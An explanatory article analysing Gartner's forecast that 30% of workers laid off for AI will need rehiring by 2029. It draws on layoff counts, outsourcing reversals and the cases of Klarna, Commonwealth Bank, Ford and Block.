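# Gartner's forecast that 30% of workers laid off because of AI will need to be rehired by 2029

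## Gartner, AI-attributed layoffs and what "rehired" can mean

On 9 September 2026 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because AI replaced them, often at a significantly higher cost. The forecast is one sentence in a press release for chief information officers (CIOs), the executives who run a company's technology, and appears among four changes in working life that Gartner wants them to prepare for. Gartner does not define "replacement by AI" or "rehired" in the release. Both terms can be read in quite different ways, which changes what the 30% means.

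### What Gartner is and who pays it

Gartner, based in Stamford, Connecticut, sells advice to executives, mostly by subscription. According to Gartner's *2025 Annual Report*, its revenue in 2025 was $6.5 billion, of which $5.1 billion came from the business it calls Insights. Subscribers get research reports, conversations with the analysts who write them, and a chatbot that answers from Gartner's material. Conferences brought in $645 million and consulting $552 million. About 13,300 organisations subscribed at the end of the year. Gartner's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) reports that the average contract was worth $388,000 a year and that about 85% of the previous year's clients had stayed.

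More than three quarters of Gartner's subscription revenue comes from customers on the technology side. Most of the rest comes from other departments, such as finance, legal, supply chain and human resources, whose head (the CHRO) also has an obvious interest in a forecast about layoffs. Gartner's quarterly filing of August 2026 described the technology customers as both users and providers of technology, so its paying customers include companies that sell AI and companies deciding whether AI lets them cut staff. Technology vendors also give Gartner's analysts more than 23,000 briefings a year.

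It is hard to say which way this pushes a forecast like the September one. A warning that layoffs will backfire gives executives a reason to buy advice on workforce planning, which Gartner sells. Vendors who market AI as a way to save on wages are unlikely to have wanted such a warning. There is no public sign that any client influenced the 30% figure. Client demand does influence which subjects Gartner covers. In the annual report, its two top executives describe a neural-network system that sifts clients' searches and questions for the most urgent topics, which analysts then write about. Gartner's publishing on AI layoffs is therefore decent evidence that executives are worried about them, but much weaker evidence about how often employers rehire.

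### What a "Gartner predicts" statement is

Gartner issues many of these predictions, which usually give a date, a group and a percentage. It calls them "strategic planning assumptions". *100 Data & Analytics Predictions Through 2026* (Duncan, 2022), the slides for a webinar by Gartner analyst Alan Duncan, describes them as Gartner's positions and "actionable advice about the future". According to the slides, the predictions' purpose is "not to be right" but to provoke thinking, and clients should treat those with distant dates as less likely to come true than those with near ones.

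One of Duncan's examples was that by 2026, 25% of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). Another was that by 2025, more than 75% of organisations would have stopped judging their customer service by the Net Promoter score, a popular survey question about whether customers would recommend a company. Neither prediction included a probability. Duncan also asked the audience how they used such predictions, and one of the answers they could choose was as "quotable quotes" that lend credibility to a business case.

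These slides are four years old, come from one analyst and concern data management, so they do not establish a company policy on forecasting. They do fit the September release rather well. In it, Gartner uses the 30% forecast to support the advice that immediately follows, which is that executives should use AI to reshape jobs and move people into new work instead of cutting staff.

Gartner has included probabilities in some past forecasts. In a note on database software, Gartner (2006) gave a probability of 0.7 to its prediction that the free database MySQL would be a serious choice for mission-critical applications by 2008. It gave another prediction in the same note a probability of 0.8. Probabilities like these let readers check a forecaster's accuracy over time. If Gartner made a hundred predictions at 0.7, about seventy should come true, and a reader who found that only forty had would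 know to trust its other predictions less.

The 30% in Gartner's September release is a share of the group of laid-off workers Gartner has in mind, not a probability. Gartner doesn't say how likely that share is or give a range around it, so a reader cannot tell whether 20% would count as a near hit or a miss. The release also contains no survey, sample or model behind the figure. It refers clients to a fuller report, *Hype Cycle for the Future of Work, 2026*, which is part of what they pay for. For everyone else, the 30% is an expert judgement of unknown origin. It could still be a good one, but they cannot check how Gartner reached it.

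### How the United States counts AI layoffs

Estimating how many workers Gartner's 30% represents requires a count of layoffs due to AI. The best-known American count of layoffs blamed on AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm that employers hire to help the people they dismiss find new jobs. Each month the firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gives. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI does the work afterwards.

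Employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in all of 2025 and 112,713 in the first seven months of 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). By early September, when Gartner made its forecast, Challenger's total for 2026 stood at 116,175. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) covers the newest monthly figure, for November. The exact number was 20,992, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. That brought the total for January to November to 142,393, and the total since 2023 to 214,218. Thirty per cent of the total since 2023 would be about 64,000 people, but this is only a rough indication of scale, because Gartner did not limit its forecast to the United States and employers will announce more cuts before 2029.

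Monthly totals vary widely. In March 2026 employers attributed 15,341 cuts to AI, a quarter of all cuts that month and more than to any other reason, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. October's figure cannot have been much above 1,300, because November's was more than sixteen times as large.

A single company may account for much of the November jump. Blumenfeld (2026), in the firm's monthly *Challenger Report*, put that month's cuts in consumer products at 16,807, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and noted that Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380. 中财网 describes the company's plan as an automation plan. If Challenger counted the announcement under AI, as seems likely, it supplied most of the month's AI total.

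The Procter & Gamble case also shows that Challenger counts planned job cuts when employers announce them, even though the cuts can take years to carry out. This matters for Gartner's forecast because some of those jobs may still exist in 2029, and workers who have not yet left them cannot be rehired.

AI's share of all job cuts rose from under 5% in 2025 to 21% in the first eleven months of 2026, partly because other cuts fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in total in those eleven months, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier, with government cuts down 92%. If the total had not fallen, the same number of AI-attributed layoffs would have made up about 12% of it. The number of AI-attributed layoffs still rose by 160%.

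### Why a stated reason is not a cause

Challenger records what employers announce and does not check afterwards whether software is now doing the work. Human Resources Director likewise notes that the 112,713 figure reflects stated reasons and does not independently measure what drove each cut.

Layoffs that follow weak sales, or a hiring spree in a better year, reflect badly on management, but a company that credits AI for them can present itself as modern and efficient. Blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes is known as AI washing. As a rough test, Human Resources Director suggests that the plan is probably ordinary cost cutting if the employer cannot point to the tasks that AI will change, or to what staff will learn to do instead.

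No one knows how much of the count is AI washing. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the idea of AI replacing workers en masse does not show up in the labour data. That is a fair objection to the most alarming stories but a weaker one to the individual announcements, because some 214,000 cuts spread over almost four years would barely register in an American labour force of roughly 170 million, even if AI had caused every one. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and that figure would be much the same whether or not employers were being truthful about AI.

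The AI total can also be too low. An employer that replaces people with software and calls it "restructuring" adds nothing to the total, and neither does one that makes no announcement. Many other cuts are hard to classify because the employer expects AI to take over the work later. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said of the November cuts that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI alongside the technology companies, and were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans". Such plans rest on predictions about what AI will do, which an employer can make in good faith and still get wrong.

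Gartner's forecast covers employees laid off "due to replacement by AI". Taken literally, that group is narrower than Challenger's, because it excludes AI washing and arguably also cuts made before AI can do the work. But the excluded workers are the ones employers seem most likely to want back. If AI does someone's old job well, the employer has little need to rehire that person. If the employer only hoped AI would do the job, or was short of money and blamed AI, someone will still have to do the work once the employer gives up that hope or sales recover. Gartner says executives make cuts that are "too deep and too soon", which suggests that it has premature cuts in mind as well. If so, much of the rehiring could be of workers AI had not replaced.

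### Who, or what, comes back

"Rehired" ordinarily means that the dismissed worker returns to the same employer (a person rehire). In surveys and news stories, rehiring often means only that the employer hires anyone to fill the eliminated role or its equivalent, perhaps under a new job title (a role refill).

Suppose an insurer dismisses 100 claims handlers, saying AI will process the claims. A year later it opens 30 posts for "AI claims specialists" who do much the same work, and six of those posts go to former handlers. The role refill rate is 30%, but the person rehire rate is 6% because 94 of the handlers never went back. A journalist could report either number as the share of AI layoffs that the insurer reversed.

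Gartner's wording suggests that the people rehired will be the same people who were laid off. Gartner writes that the laid-off employees "will need to be rehired", and a company cannot rehire someone who never worked there. When Gartner (2026) restated the forecast on 28 October, it again described the dismissed employees as the ones who return.

Gartner argues that workforce cuts "deplete talent pipelines and erode institutional knowledge", and that competition for scarce workers will then push up the cost of hiring. A talent pipeline is the supply of junior staff who gain the experience to fill senior roles later. Institutional knowledge is what staff know about how their organisation works, much of it unwritten.

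A company can rebuild a talent pipeline with any capable beginners, so this part of the argument only requires refilling roles. Institutional knowledge favours rehiring the same people, because a former claims handler already knows which exceptions the insurer makes and whom to ask about them, while a newcomer has to learn this from the remaining staff. Gartner also expects recruitment, training and onboarding to become more expensive, and a returning employee needs less of all three than a newcomer. (Former employees may hold out for better pay, but Gartner does not mention pay in this passage.) The reasoning could support a forecast of either kind, but it does not show that the workers hired will be the same ones who were laid off.

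The phrase "need to be" creates a smaller ambiguity. An employer can need its former staff and still not rehire them, because they have found other work or because it would rather accept worse service than admit the mistake. In September Gartner forecast a need, which nobody can count directly. Anyone who wants to test the forecast has to count actual hires instead, and first has to decide whether hiring someone new into the old job counts as rehiring.

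## Outsourcing reversals before AI, 1990s to 2010s

Companies that took back outsourced computing work in the 2000s also had to choose between rehiring their former staff and hiring new people. These reversals are probably the closest well-documented precedent for what Gartner forecasts, because the employers gave up staff when someone else seemed able to do the work for less, and later reversed the decision.

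Researchers call it backsourcing when a company brings outsourced work back in-house. *Information Systems Backsourcing* (von Bary and Westner, 2018), a review of 31 academic publications, explains that the term refers to who controls the work, regardless of the country where it is done. A company can therefore backsource some jobs while sending others abroad.

### Why companies outsourced and what disappointed them

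The modern era of IT outsourcing began in 1989, when Eastman Kodak handed its IT services to a group of suppliers led by IBM. Worldwide spending rose from $40 billion in 1996 to $71 billion in 2003, according to an estimate quoted in *IT backsourcing* (McLaughlin and Peppard, 2006), a study of reversed outsourcing contracts. Clients mostly hoped to save money, since a supplier that runs computers for many companies can spread its costs. Some wanted skills they lacked or cash from selling their equipment, some were glad to be rid of a troublesome department, and many were also copying other companies. Companies also outsourced help desks and call centres, often to countries with lower wages.

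Many clients then paid more than they had expected. McLaughlin and Peppard describe one possible cause, the "winner's curse", in which a supplier bids too low to win the contract, then recovers the money by charging extra for urgent work that the contract left out. In a 2005 study by the consultancy Deloitte, 70% of firms named cost savings as a major reason for outsourcing, and 37% had paid extra for services they thought their contracts covered. Only 25 organisations took part, according to Amble (2005) in *Tide turning against outsourcing*.

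Clients also lost control. A contract fixes what the supplier must deliver, but the client's needs keep changing. A systems engineer who had been through outsourcing at the American bank Bank One recalled that after the signing "we didn't move at all beyond that date" in adopting new technology. A client that had transferred its specialists could also struggle to judge the quality of the supplier's work.

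### JPMorgan Chase and IBM

In December 2002 JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract for IBM to run its data centres, help desks, desktop computing and networks. The bank's vice chairman said the deal would "accelerate our pace of innovation while reducing costs", according to the trade magazine Baseline. About 4,000 employees and contractors were to move to IBM.

The move unsettled employees, who had to interview at IBM for their own jobs, according to *Backsourcing Pain*, an article in CIO magazine. IBM told some of them that those jobs would probably disappear within a year or two. Some left as soon as they could. IBM also cut the pay of most of the consultants working for the bank and eventually let many of them go.

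The bank cancelled the contract after 21 months, possibly for reasons other than IBM's service. In July 2004 JPMorgan had merged with Bank One, whose chief executive, Jamie Dimon, became president of the merged bank. Dimon had already scrapped a $2 billion contract with IBM and AT&T at Bank One, as McDougall (2004) recounts in *Chase Cancels IBM Outsourcing Deal, True To Its President's Form*. The new head of technology also came from Bank One. The merged bank said it was now large enough to run its own systems well. In Finextra's *JPMorgan Chase's excessive tech spending killed IBM outsourcing deal*, Paul Strassmann instead blamed the bank's spending on technology, which he put at about $28,300 per employee, against $12,700 at comparable banks. He argued that no supplier could have made up for that. The bank promised innovation and efficiency both when it outsourced the work and when it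 took the work back.

An analyst quoted in Bank Systems & Technology's *JPMorgan Chase Cancels Outsourcing Deal With IBM* said the bank would be rehiring the same 4,000 people. A JPMorgan spokesperson told CIO that staff "simply changed employers, not jobs". Some of the 4,000 had already left, so this cannot be true of all of them. Those who returned could still lose their jobs. David Rosario, a network engineer who went to IBM and back, found Bank One staff doing the same work and soon saw his own job on a list of 12 that his department would cut, though he had already lined up another post at the bank. Current and former employees described stalled projects and poor morale, while the bank called the transition smooth.

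At the same time, the bank was moving other work abroad. It expected to directly employ roughly 3,000 people in India by the end of 2005, in call-centre, accounting and operations jobs, according to CIO Insight's *Prominent "Opponent" of Offshoring, Isn't* (2005). The press had cast the bank's technology chief, Austin Adams, as a defender of American jobs, but he told the magazine that this was very much a misreading.

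### Sainsbury's and Accenture

The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's outsourced its IT to the consultancy Accenture in November 2000. It hoped to cut £35 million a year from an IT budget of £200 million, according to the trade news site Fruitnet.

In 2004 Sainsbury's chief executive, Justin King, said that the company's automated depots were not fully working and that the IT systems built to support them "have not delivered". IT was also costing a larger share of sales than it had three years earlier. Progressive Grocer's *Sainsbury's Dumps Inefficient Systems* reports that the company went back to managing stock levels by hand and wrote off £120 million of supply-chain assets and £140 million of IT systems. Accenture accepted responsibility for the wider IT programme, including some supply-chain systems, but told Tech Monitor that its contract did not cover the automation inside the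 four new depots. Some of the £260 million write-off may therefore be due more to poor automation than to poor outsourcing.

The two companies announced the end of the contract in October 2005. In their joint statement (Accenture, 2005), Sainsbury's said it was time to "rebuild its expertise back in-house" and credited Accenture with more stable systems and lower operating costs. Statements like this are negotiated, so they are weak evidence about what went wrong.

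About 700 Accenture staff were working on Sainsbury's systems at the time, according to Personnel Today's *Supermarket giant scraps IT outsourcing deal*. In 2006, 470 IT staff moved to Sainsbury's. If they all came from the 700, about two thirds of the supplier's team moved. Some may have joined Accenture after 2000 and been new to Sainsbury's payroll, so the share of the original staff who returned could be much lower.

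Fruitnet puts the one-off cost of bringing Sainsbury's IT back in-house at around £65 million and the expected saving at £40 million a year, which would repay the cost in under two years. Sainsbury's had earlier expected to save £35 million a year by outsourcing its IT. Both savings figures are forecasts by a company defending a decision it had just made.

### General Motors

General Motors (GM) reversed its outsourcing on a larger scale, and mostly needed new people. According to Levin (2013), in *General Motors wants to be the '$150 billion startup'*, a crucial GM computer broke down in 2011, and the chief executive, Dan Akerson, was shocked to learn how much responsibility the company had given to outside suppliers. In February 2012 GM hired Randy Mott as chief information officer. That October it announced it would take on 3,000 Hewlett-Packard employees who already worked on GM projects.

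The 3,000 workers from Hewlett-Packard were part of GM's plan to hire 10,000 programmers and software experts over three to five years, as Krisher (2012) reports in *GM to hire 3,000 workers from Hewlett-Packard (Update)*. GM also planned to open four new IT centres and cut its data centres from 23 to two. If the 3,000 counted towards the 10,000, GM still had to find about 7,000 people elsewhere. Most of the hiring was then role refill at best, and some of the jobs were probably new. Henderson's *IT insourcing earns GM praise, but no trend expected* quotes observers who saw a correction at one company and did not expect many others to follow.

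### What the research found about causes

*Information Systems Backsourcing* (Veltri, Saunders and Kavan, 2008) divides the causes of backsourcing into problems and opportunities. The problems are rising costs, poor service, loss of control and a supplier without the right know-how. The opportunities come from changes at the client, such as new executives, a merger or a decision that IT has become more important. The paper's evidence included 33 cases reported in the press. JPMorgan's reversal fits the opportunities group better than the problems group, while GM's belongs in both.

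Among the 31 publications that von Bary and Westner reviewed, 19 discuss disappointed expectations, 13 discuss changes inside the client and 12 discuss outside changes such as mergers. These counts reflect what researchers wrote about, and the review does not rank the causes by importance. Only three publications cover how to hire or rehire staff, the topic most relevant to Gartner's forecast.

McLaughlin and Peppard tabulated nine reversed contracts from news reports and company statements. They found that companies usually outsourced to save money but seldom gave missed savings as the main reason for bringing the work back in-house. More common reasons were regaining control and flexibility, and new management. They warn that the real reasons were often hard to establish, since a company in a legal dispute has little to gain from being frank.

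*The application development outsourcing contract decision* (Whitten, 2004), a dissertation, provides the most detailed comparison between clients who left their suppliers and clients who stayed. Whitten surveyed managers who had outsourced software development. Of the 160 managers whose answers Whitten analysed, 53 had taken the work back, 38 had changed supplier and 69 had kept theirs. Each group had a separate questionnaire, and the group sizes do not show how common each choice was.

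Managers who had taken work back were much less satisfied with the supplier's service than those who had changed supplier, who were nearly as satisfied as those who had stayed. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the supplier understood its users' needs, managers who had taken work back gave an average of 3.7, compared with 5.1 for those who had changed supplier and 5.3 for those who had stayed. The average scores for dependability were 4.0, 5.2 and 5.6, respectively. However, the managers answered after making their decisions, and people who have just ended a contract have a reason to remember it unfavorably.

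In a 2006 paper, Whitten and Dorothy Leidner add that the working relationship matters separately from the service. As von Bary and Westner summarise it, bad service makes a client more likely to end the contract. If the relationship is also bad, the client is more likely to take the work back than to try another supplier.

### How often companies took work back

Reversals look common in surveys from the mid-2000s. The consultancy Diamond found that 47% of companies had ended an outsourcing arrangement early in the previous year, and 43% of those had brought the work in-house, according to CIO's *Just Say "Know"*. That is about 20% of all companies surveyed (47% × 43%). But a company with thirty contracts counts toward that 20% even if it took back only one, so the share of outsourced work that returned must have been much smaller.

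Figures for outsourcing reversals vary widely with the definition used. Amble reports that a quarter of the organisations in Deloitte's 2005 study had brought functions back in-house, while McLaughlin and Peppard quote 64% from the same study, apparently for a different measure.

A third figure is close to Gartner's 30%, but it counts outsourcing arrangements, whereas Gartner's forecast counts people. Whitten's introduction cites earlier work by Mary Lacity and Leslie Willcocks for the claim that 34% of outsourcing "is brought back in-house". In the abstract, however, about a third of contracts are "discontinued", which includes renegotiating with the same supplier and switching to a new one. If the abstract is right, the share that came back in-house was well below a third.

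Most outsourced work probably never came back. Nobody seems to have counted the jobs, but most of the indirect evidence supports this. Ralph Schonenbach, who ran an outsourcing consultancy, told CIO that bringing work back is so disruptive that "most people don't do it", though his firm had an interest in clients believing this. McLaughlin and Peppard likewise report that most unhappy clients tried to work things out with their suppliers. Demand also kept growing. In a survey covered by Computerwoche's *IT outsourcing loses a little steam, study shows*, 47% of companies had cancelled a contract or dismissed a supplier in the previous year, yet 64% planned to send more work offshore, down from 86% in 2004.

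Reversals could be quick when they happened. At least five of McLaughlin and Peppard's nine contracts ended within two and a half years of signing, although most were meant to run for seven or ten. An employer that cut staff for AI in 2026 could therefore plausibly change course before 2029. But all nine cases made the news, and an abrupt cancellation is more newsworthy than a contract that runs out.

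### How far the comparison with AI layoffs holds

The strongest parallel between outsourcing and AI layoffs is that the company loses what its departing staff knew. The unhappy clients Whitten described had suppliers who did not understand their users, and an AI system that works only from a company's written records may fall short in the same way.

Gartner treats lost institutional knowledge as a reason employers will need to rehire, but Von Bary and Westner, writing about outsourcing, list it among the barriers to taking work back, because a company that has lost too much knowledge may find rebuilding uneconomic. The same employer could badly need its old staff and still be unable to restore the department they had worked in.

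Outsourcing reversals differ from AI layoffs mainly in where the staff went. At JPMorgan and Sainsbury's, much of the old team, or its successors, was still together at the supplier, working on the client's systems. A supplier that loses a contract has less work for those people and good reason to let them go. When Bedfordshire County Council in England ended a contract with Hyder Business Services in 2005, 547 staff moved to the council. But the British bank HBOS struggled to persuade people to return from IBM after cancelling a £700 million contract in 2002. Workers laid off because of AI move to different employers or occupations, or retire, so no single company can transfer them back. A smaller proportion of them is therefore likely to return, although those still out of work may be easier to rehire than people with a job at IBM.

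Outsourced work was also still being done by people, so when a contract ended, someone else had to do all of it. Every client in McLaughlin and Peppard's table seems to have taken back everything. An employer disappointed by AI can keep the software for whatever it does well. For example, an insurer that dismissed 100 claims handlers might find that its software handles routine claims but fails on unusual ones, and refill only 20 of the jobs. That would count as 20% rehiring even though the automation had mostly worked.

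Improvements in AI may also discourage rehiring. The Bank One engineer complained that technology did not improve under a long contract, but AI software improves from year to year, so an employer whose system performs badly in 2026 can reasonably wait for a better version before hiring anyone. How long it can wait depends on how much harm the bad service does.

An employer that laid people off because of AI has no outsourcing supplier to pay off. Bedfordshire paid £7.7 million to leave its outsourcing contract, and HBOS's exit cost tens of millions of pounds in penalties and transition expenses. *The strategic choice to continue outsourcing, switch vendors, or backsource* (Whitten et al., 2010) found that clients facing high switching costs preferred to stay with their supplier and were least inclined to take work back. An employer that regrets an AI layoff can start rehiring with one job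 advertisement and never announce the reversal. Small reversals should therefore be easier than they were under outsourcing, but much harder for outsiders to count.

The outsourcing cases only partly support Gartner's claim that rehiring will often cost significantly more. CIO reports that running IT in-house routinely costs more than outsourcing it, at least in the short term. Over a longer period, bringing it back could save money. Sainsbury's expected to recover its £65 million, and the Australian bank Suncorp claimed to have saved A$120 million and created 80 jobs by taking back the outsourced IT of an insurer it had bought. But Suncorp already ran very similar systems, and an employer rebuilding a dismissed department would not have that advantage.

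A company can also bring work back without rehiring the people who lost it or returning it to their country. JPMorgan took back its data centres while building up its own call-centre staff in India, and the research firm Forrester has forecast that employers will refill offshore many of the jobs they cut for AI. Those hires would count only as role refills.

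## Companies that reversed AI job cuts, 2025 to mid-2026

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Ford are three of the best-known companies to admit that they expected too much of AI and then turn back to human workers. Few of the people involved, if any, had lost a job to AI and then returned to it, although news stories often describe such reversals as rehiring.

### Klarna

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced the first month's results from a customer service chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. According to Klarna (2024), the chatbot had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said customers settled their problems in under two minutes instead of 11 and were about as satisfied as those who dealt with a human. It expected the chatbot to add $40 million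 to its profit that year.

The 700 agents worked for large outside suppliers that sold customer service to Klarna, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna now needed a little more than 2,000 of the suppliers' agents, down from 3,000, and the $40 million was what it would no longer pay the suppliers. Some agents may well have lost their jobs, but a supplier can also move agents to another client, and nobody seems to have published a count of the job losses.

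Klarna's own workforce shrank because the company stopped recruiting in October 2023 and did not replace people who left. It had laid off about 800 employees in 2022, but Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the layoffs followed a change in investors' mood and that none of the 800 worked in customer service. The trade publication CX Dive reported that Klarna laid off workers when it introduced the chatbot. Siemiatkowski has an interest in denying this, but his account is more detailed, and the 2022 layoffs came more than a year before the chatbot.

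In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cutting costs, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". The Star also ran the interview, as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Siemiatkowski gave no figures for the decline, so it is hard to know how bad the service had become. The satisfaction scores from 2024 don't settle the question, because they covered a single month. Also, if the chatbot took mostly the easier chats, its average score would be a poor measure of the service that customers with difficult problems received.

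Klarna then began a trial in which human agents worked from home and chose their hours. Siemiatkowski compared the arrangement to driving for Uber and hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna customers. Only two agents had started when he gave the interview. Klarna's long-term aim was to replace the few thousand agents it still used through suppliers, so the trial was closer to bringing outsourced work back in-house than to reversing an AI layoff. He did not mention bringing back any of the agents the chatbot had displaced.

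Klarna also kept automating. Julie Geller, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, told CX Dive that the lesson was to use AI to support human agents rather than replace them. That fits Klarna's statements about quality better than its staffing decisions. By November 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700, and Siemiatkowski put the total saving at $60 million. In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he expected Klarna's workforce to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, since about 20% of employees leave each year. Klarna had decided that customers should always be able to reach a person, which requires some human agents but perhaps not many.

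### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line. The bot sorted incoming calls, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. A bank spokesman quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) said automating simple queries was part of making it easier and faster for customers to get help.

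The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. Even if this was correct, it looks like a weak basis for cutting 45 jobs. That is about 44 calls a week for each worker, or nine per working day, and a full-time call-centre worker would normally answer many more unless the calls were very long. The bank was probably counting on further reductions, or had other reasons for the cut.

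Union members said calls were increasing. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank was offering staff overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank refused to be open about call volumes.

In August the bank withdrew the 45 redundancies and apologised. A spokesperson said in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* that the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant". Under Australian law, a job is genuinely redundant only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do it, so the bank was conceding that it still needed people to do this work. It did not concede that the bot had performed badly or that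 the union was right that calls had increased. But the bank would have had little reason to back down so completely if it was really receiving 2,000 fewer calls a week and needed fewer staff as a result.

Commonwealth Bank gave the 45 workers a choice between keeping their current role, moving to another one, and leaving with a payout. It has not said how many chose each. Most or all of them had apparently not yet left, since they could carry on in the same jobs. The bank did not have to recruit or train anyone, so the mistake probably cost it little. The workers suffered more. The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, said in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* that they had spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills. She also accused the bank of using AI as a cover for cutting costs, which would make this a case of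 AI washing.

The union's involvement probably explains why the bank reversed the cuts only about a month after announcing them. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the union credited weeks of pressure from the bank's workers. The workers could see how many calls were coming in, and the tribunal case gave the bank a reason to check its figures before the staff had left. Without a union, an employer might discover the same mistake six months later and have to rehire. Countries and industries with the strongest unions may therefore see less rehiring, even if their employers misjudge AI just as often.

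### Ford

In June 2026, Ford said it had relied too heavily on AI and automated checks for vehicle quality control. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, told Bloomberg that "we brought back technical specialists", according to Anderson in *Ford Just Learned AI Isn't Better*. Charles Poon, vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had misjudged what AI could do by itself (Quartz, 2026). The automated systems included 900 AI cameras, which missed defects that experienced engineers caught, according to CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short*.

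Over three years, Ford added about 350 veteran engineers, known inside the company as "gray beards". They train younger colleagues, look for defects before parts reach the factory and reprogram the AI tools that had fallen short.

Many outlets reported all 350 as rehires in their headlines, including The Next Web in *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). In a statement quoted by Motor1, Ford said it added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Promoted engineers had never left, and "new talent" would normally mean people who had not worked at Ford before. Rogelberg (2026), in Fortune, describes the group as a mix of former Ford employees and people from its suppliers. Motor1 says "some" were former employees and Anderson says "many", while Reid, in *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After AI Misses Quality Marks*, says that Ford rehired, recruited and promoted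 them. Ford does not appear to have published a breakdown, so former employees could number a few dozen or make up well over half of the group.

There is also no sign that Ford had laid off any of these former employees because of AI. The hiring began around 2023, when employers were only starting to name AI as a reason for job cuts, and veteran engineers also leave through retirement, buyouts and ordinary cost cutting. Ford may have let its expertise decline because it trusted the automated systems, which would be a mistake similar to laying off workers for AI too early.

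Ford is still good evidence for Gartner's point about institutional knowledge. Its engineers evidently knew things about how parts fail that were missing from both its design requirements and its AI tools. In 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the initial quality study by JD Power, a market research firm, for the first time in 16 years. The study covers problems that new owners report in the first 90 days, so it misses faults that appear later. In 2025 Ford issued more recalls than any carmaker ever had in a single year, though recalls often involve older vehicles.

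The engineers' contribution to the ranking is hard to separate from the AI's. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news stories about harm from AI. The title of its entry on Ford, OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), attributes the recalls to AI failures. Yet the monitor's assessment of one news story in that entry finds no harm or malfunction, and treats two of Ford's AI inspection systems as part of a successful strategy. Both views are defensible, since the tools missed defects when Ford relied on them too much and seem to have become more useful once experienced engineers worked on them.

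### Block, which has not reversed its cuts

A list of reversals leaves out employers that did not reverse their cuts, such as Block, the American company behind Cash App and Square payment terminals. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), chief executive Jack Dorsey announced that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Dorsey attributed the cuts to AI tools, and Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day, according to *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

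According to Fortune (2026), Dorsey later said that he and other executives chose the number by asking how few people Block would need to keep the service running, satisfy regulators, and meet its promises to investors while rebuilding the company around AI. They were estimating how small a company could do this with the latest tools, not counting jobs that software had already taken over. Critics thought AI wasn't the real reason for the cuts. One of them, quoted by VentureBeat, noted that Block had grown from 3,900 employees to 12,500 in the three years to December 2022 and said it was now reversing that excessive hiring. Block had already cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025.

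Within weeks of laying off 4,000 workers, Block rehired at least four of them. One, a design engineer, said his layoff had been a clerical error. A recruiter returned after his manager appealed to the company's leaders. A technical lead said the leaders had agreed to rehire some of his teammates after he argued that critical work was understaffed, though his team would remain smaller than before. These accounts come from LinkedIn posts summarised in Particle.news' *Block Rehires At Least Four Workers After 4,000 Layoffs*. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) found no indication of a wider rehiring plan.

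Block has since reported favourable results to investors. In Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), from May, Dorsey wrote that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to its live software as in January. Part of that increase may come from having fewer engineers. If engineering shrank by 40%, like the company as a whole, total changes rose by about 50%. Block also said that each change was now less likely to cause a fault. In August, according to Adams's *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (2026), Dorsey said the company was releasing products faster and that other businesses could copy its approach.

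Dorsey has a commercial interest in people believing that AI let Block operate with 4,000 fewer people. Block has launched a product called Builderlab, which offers its internal AI tools to other companies, and it expected its first direct revenue from AI tools in the last quarter of 2026.

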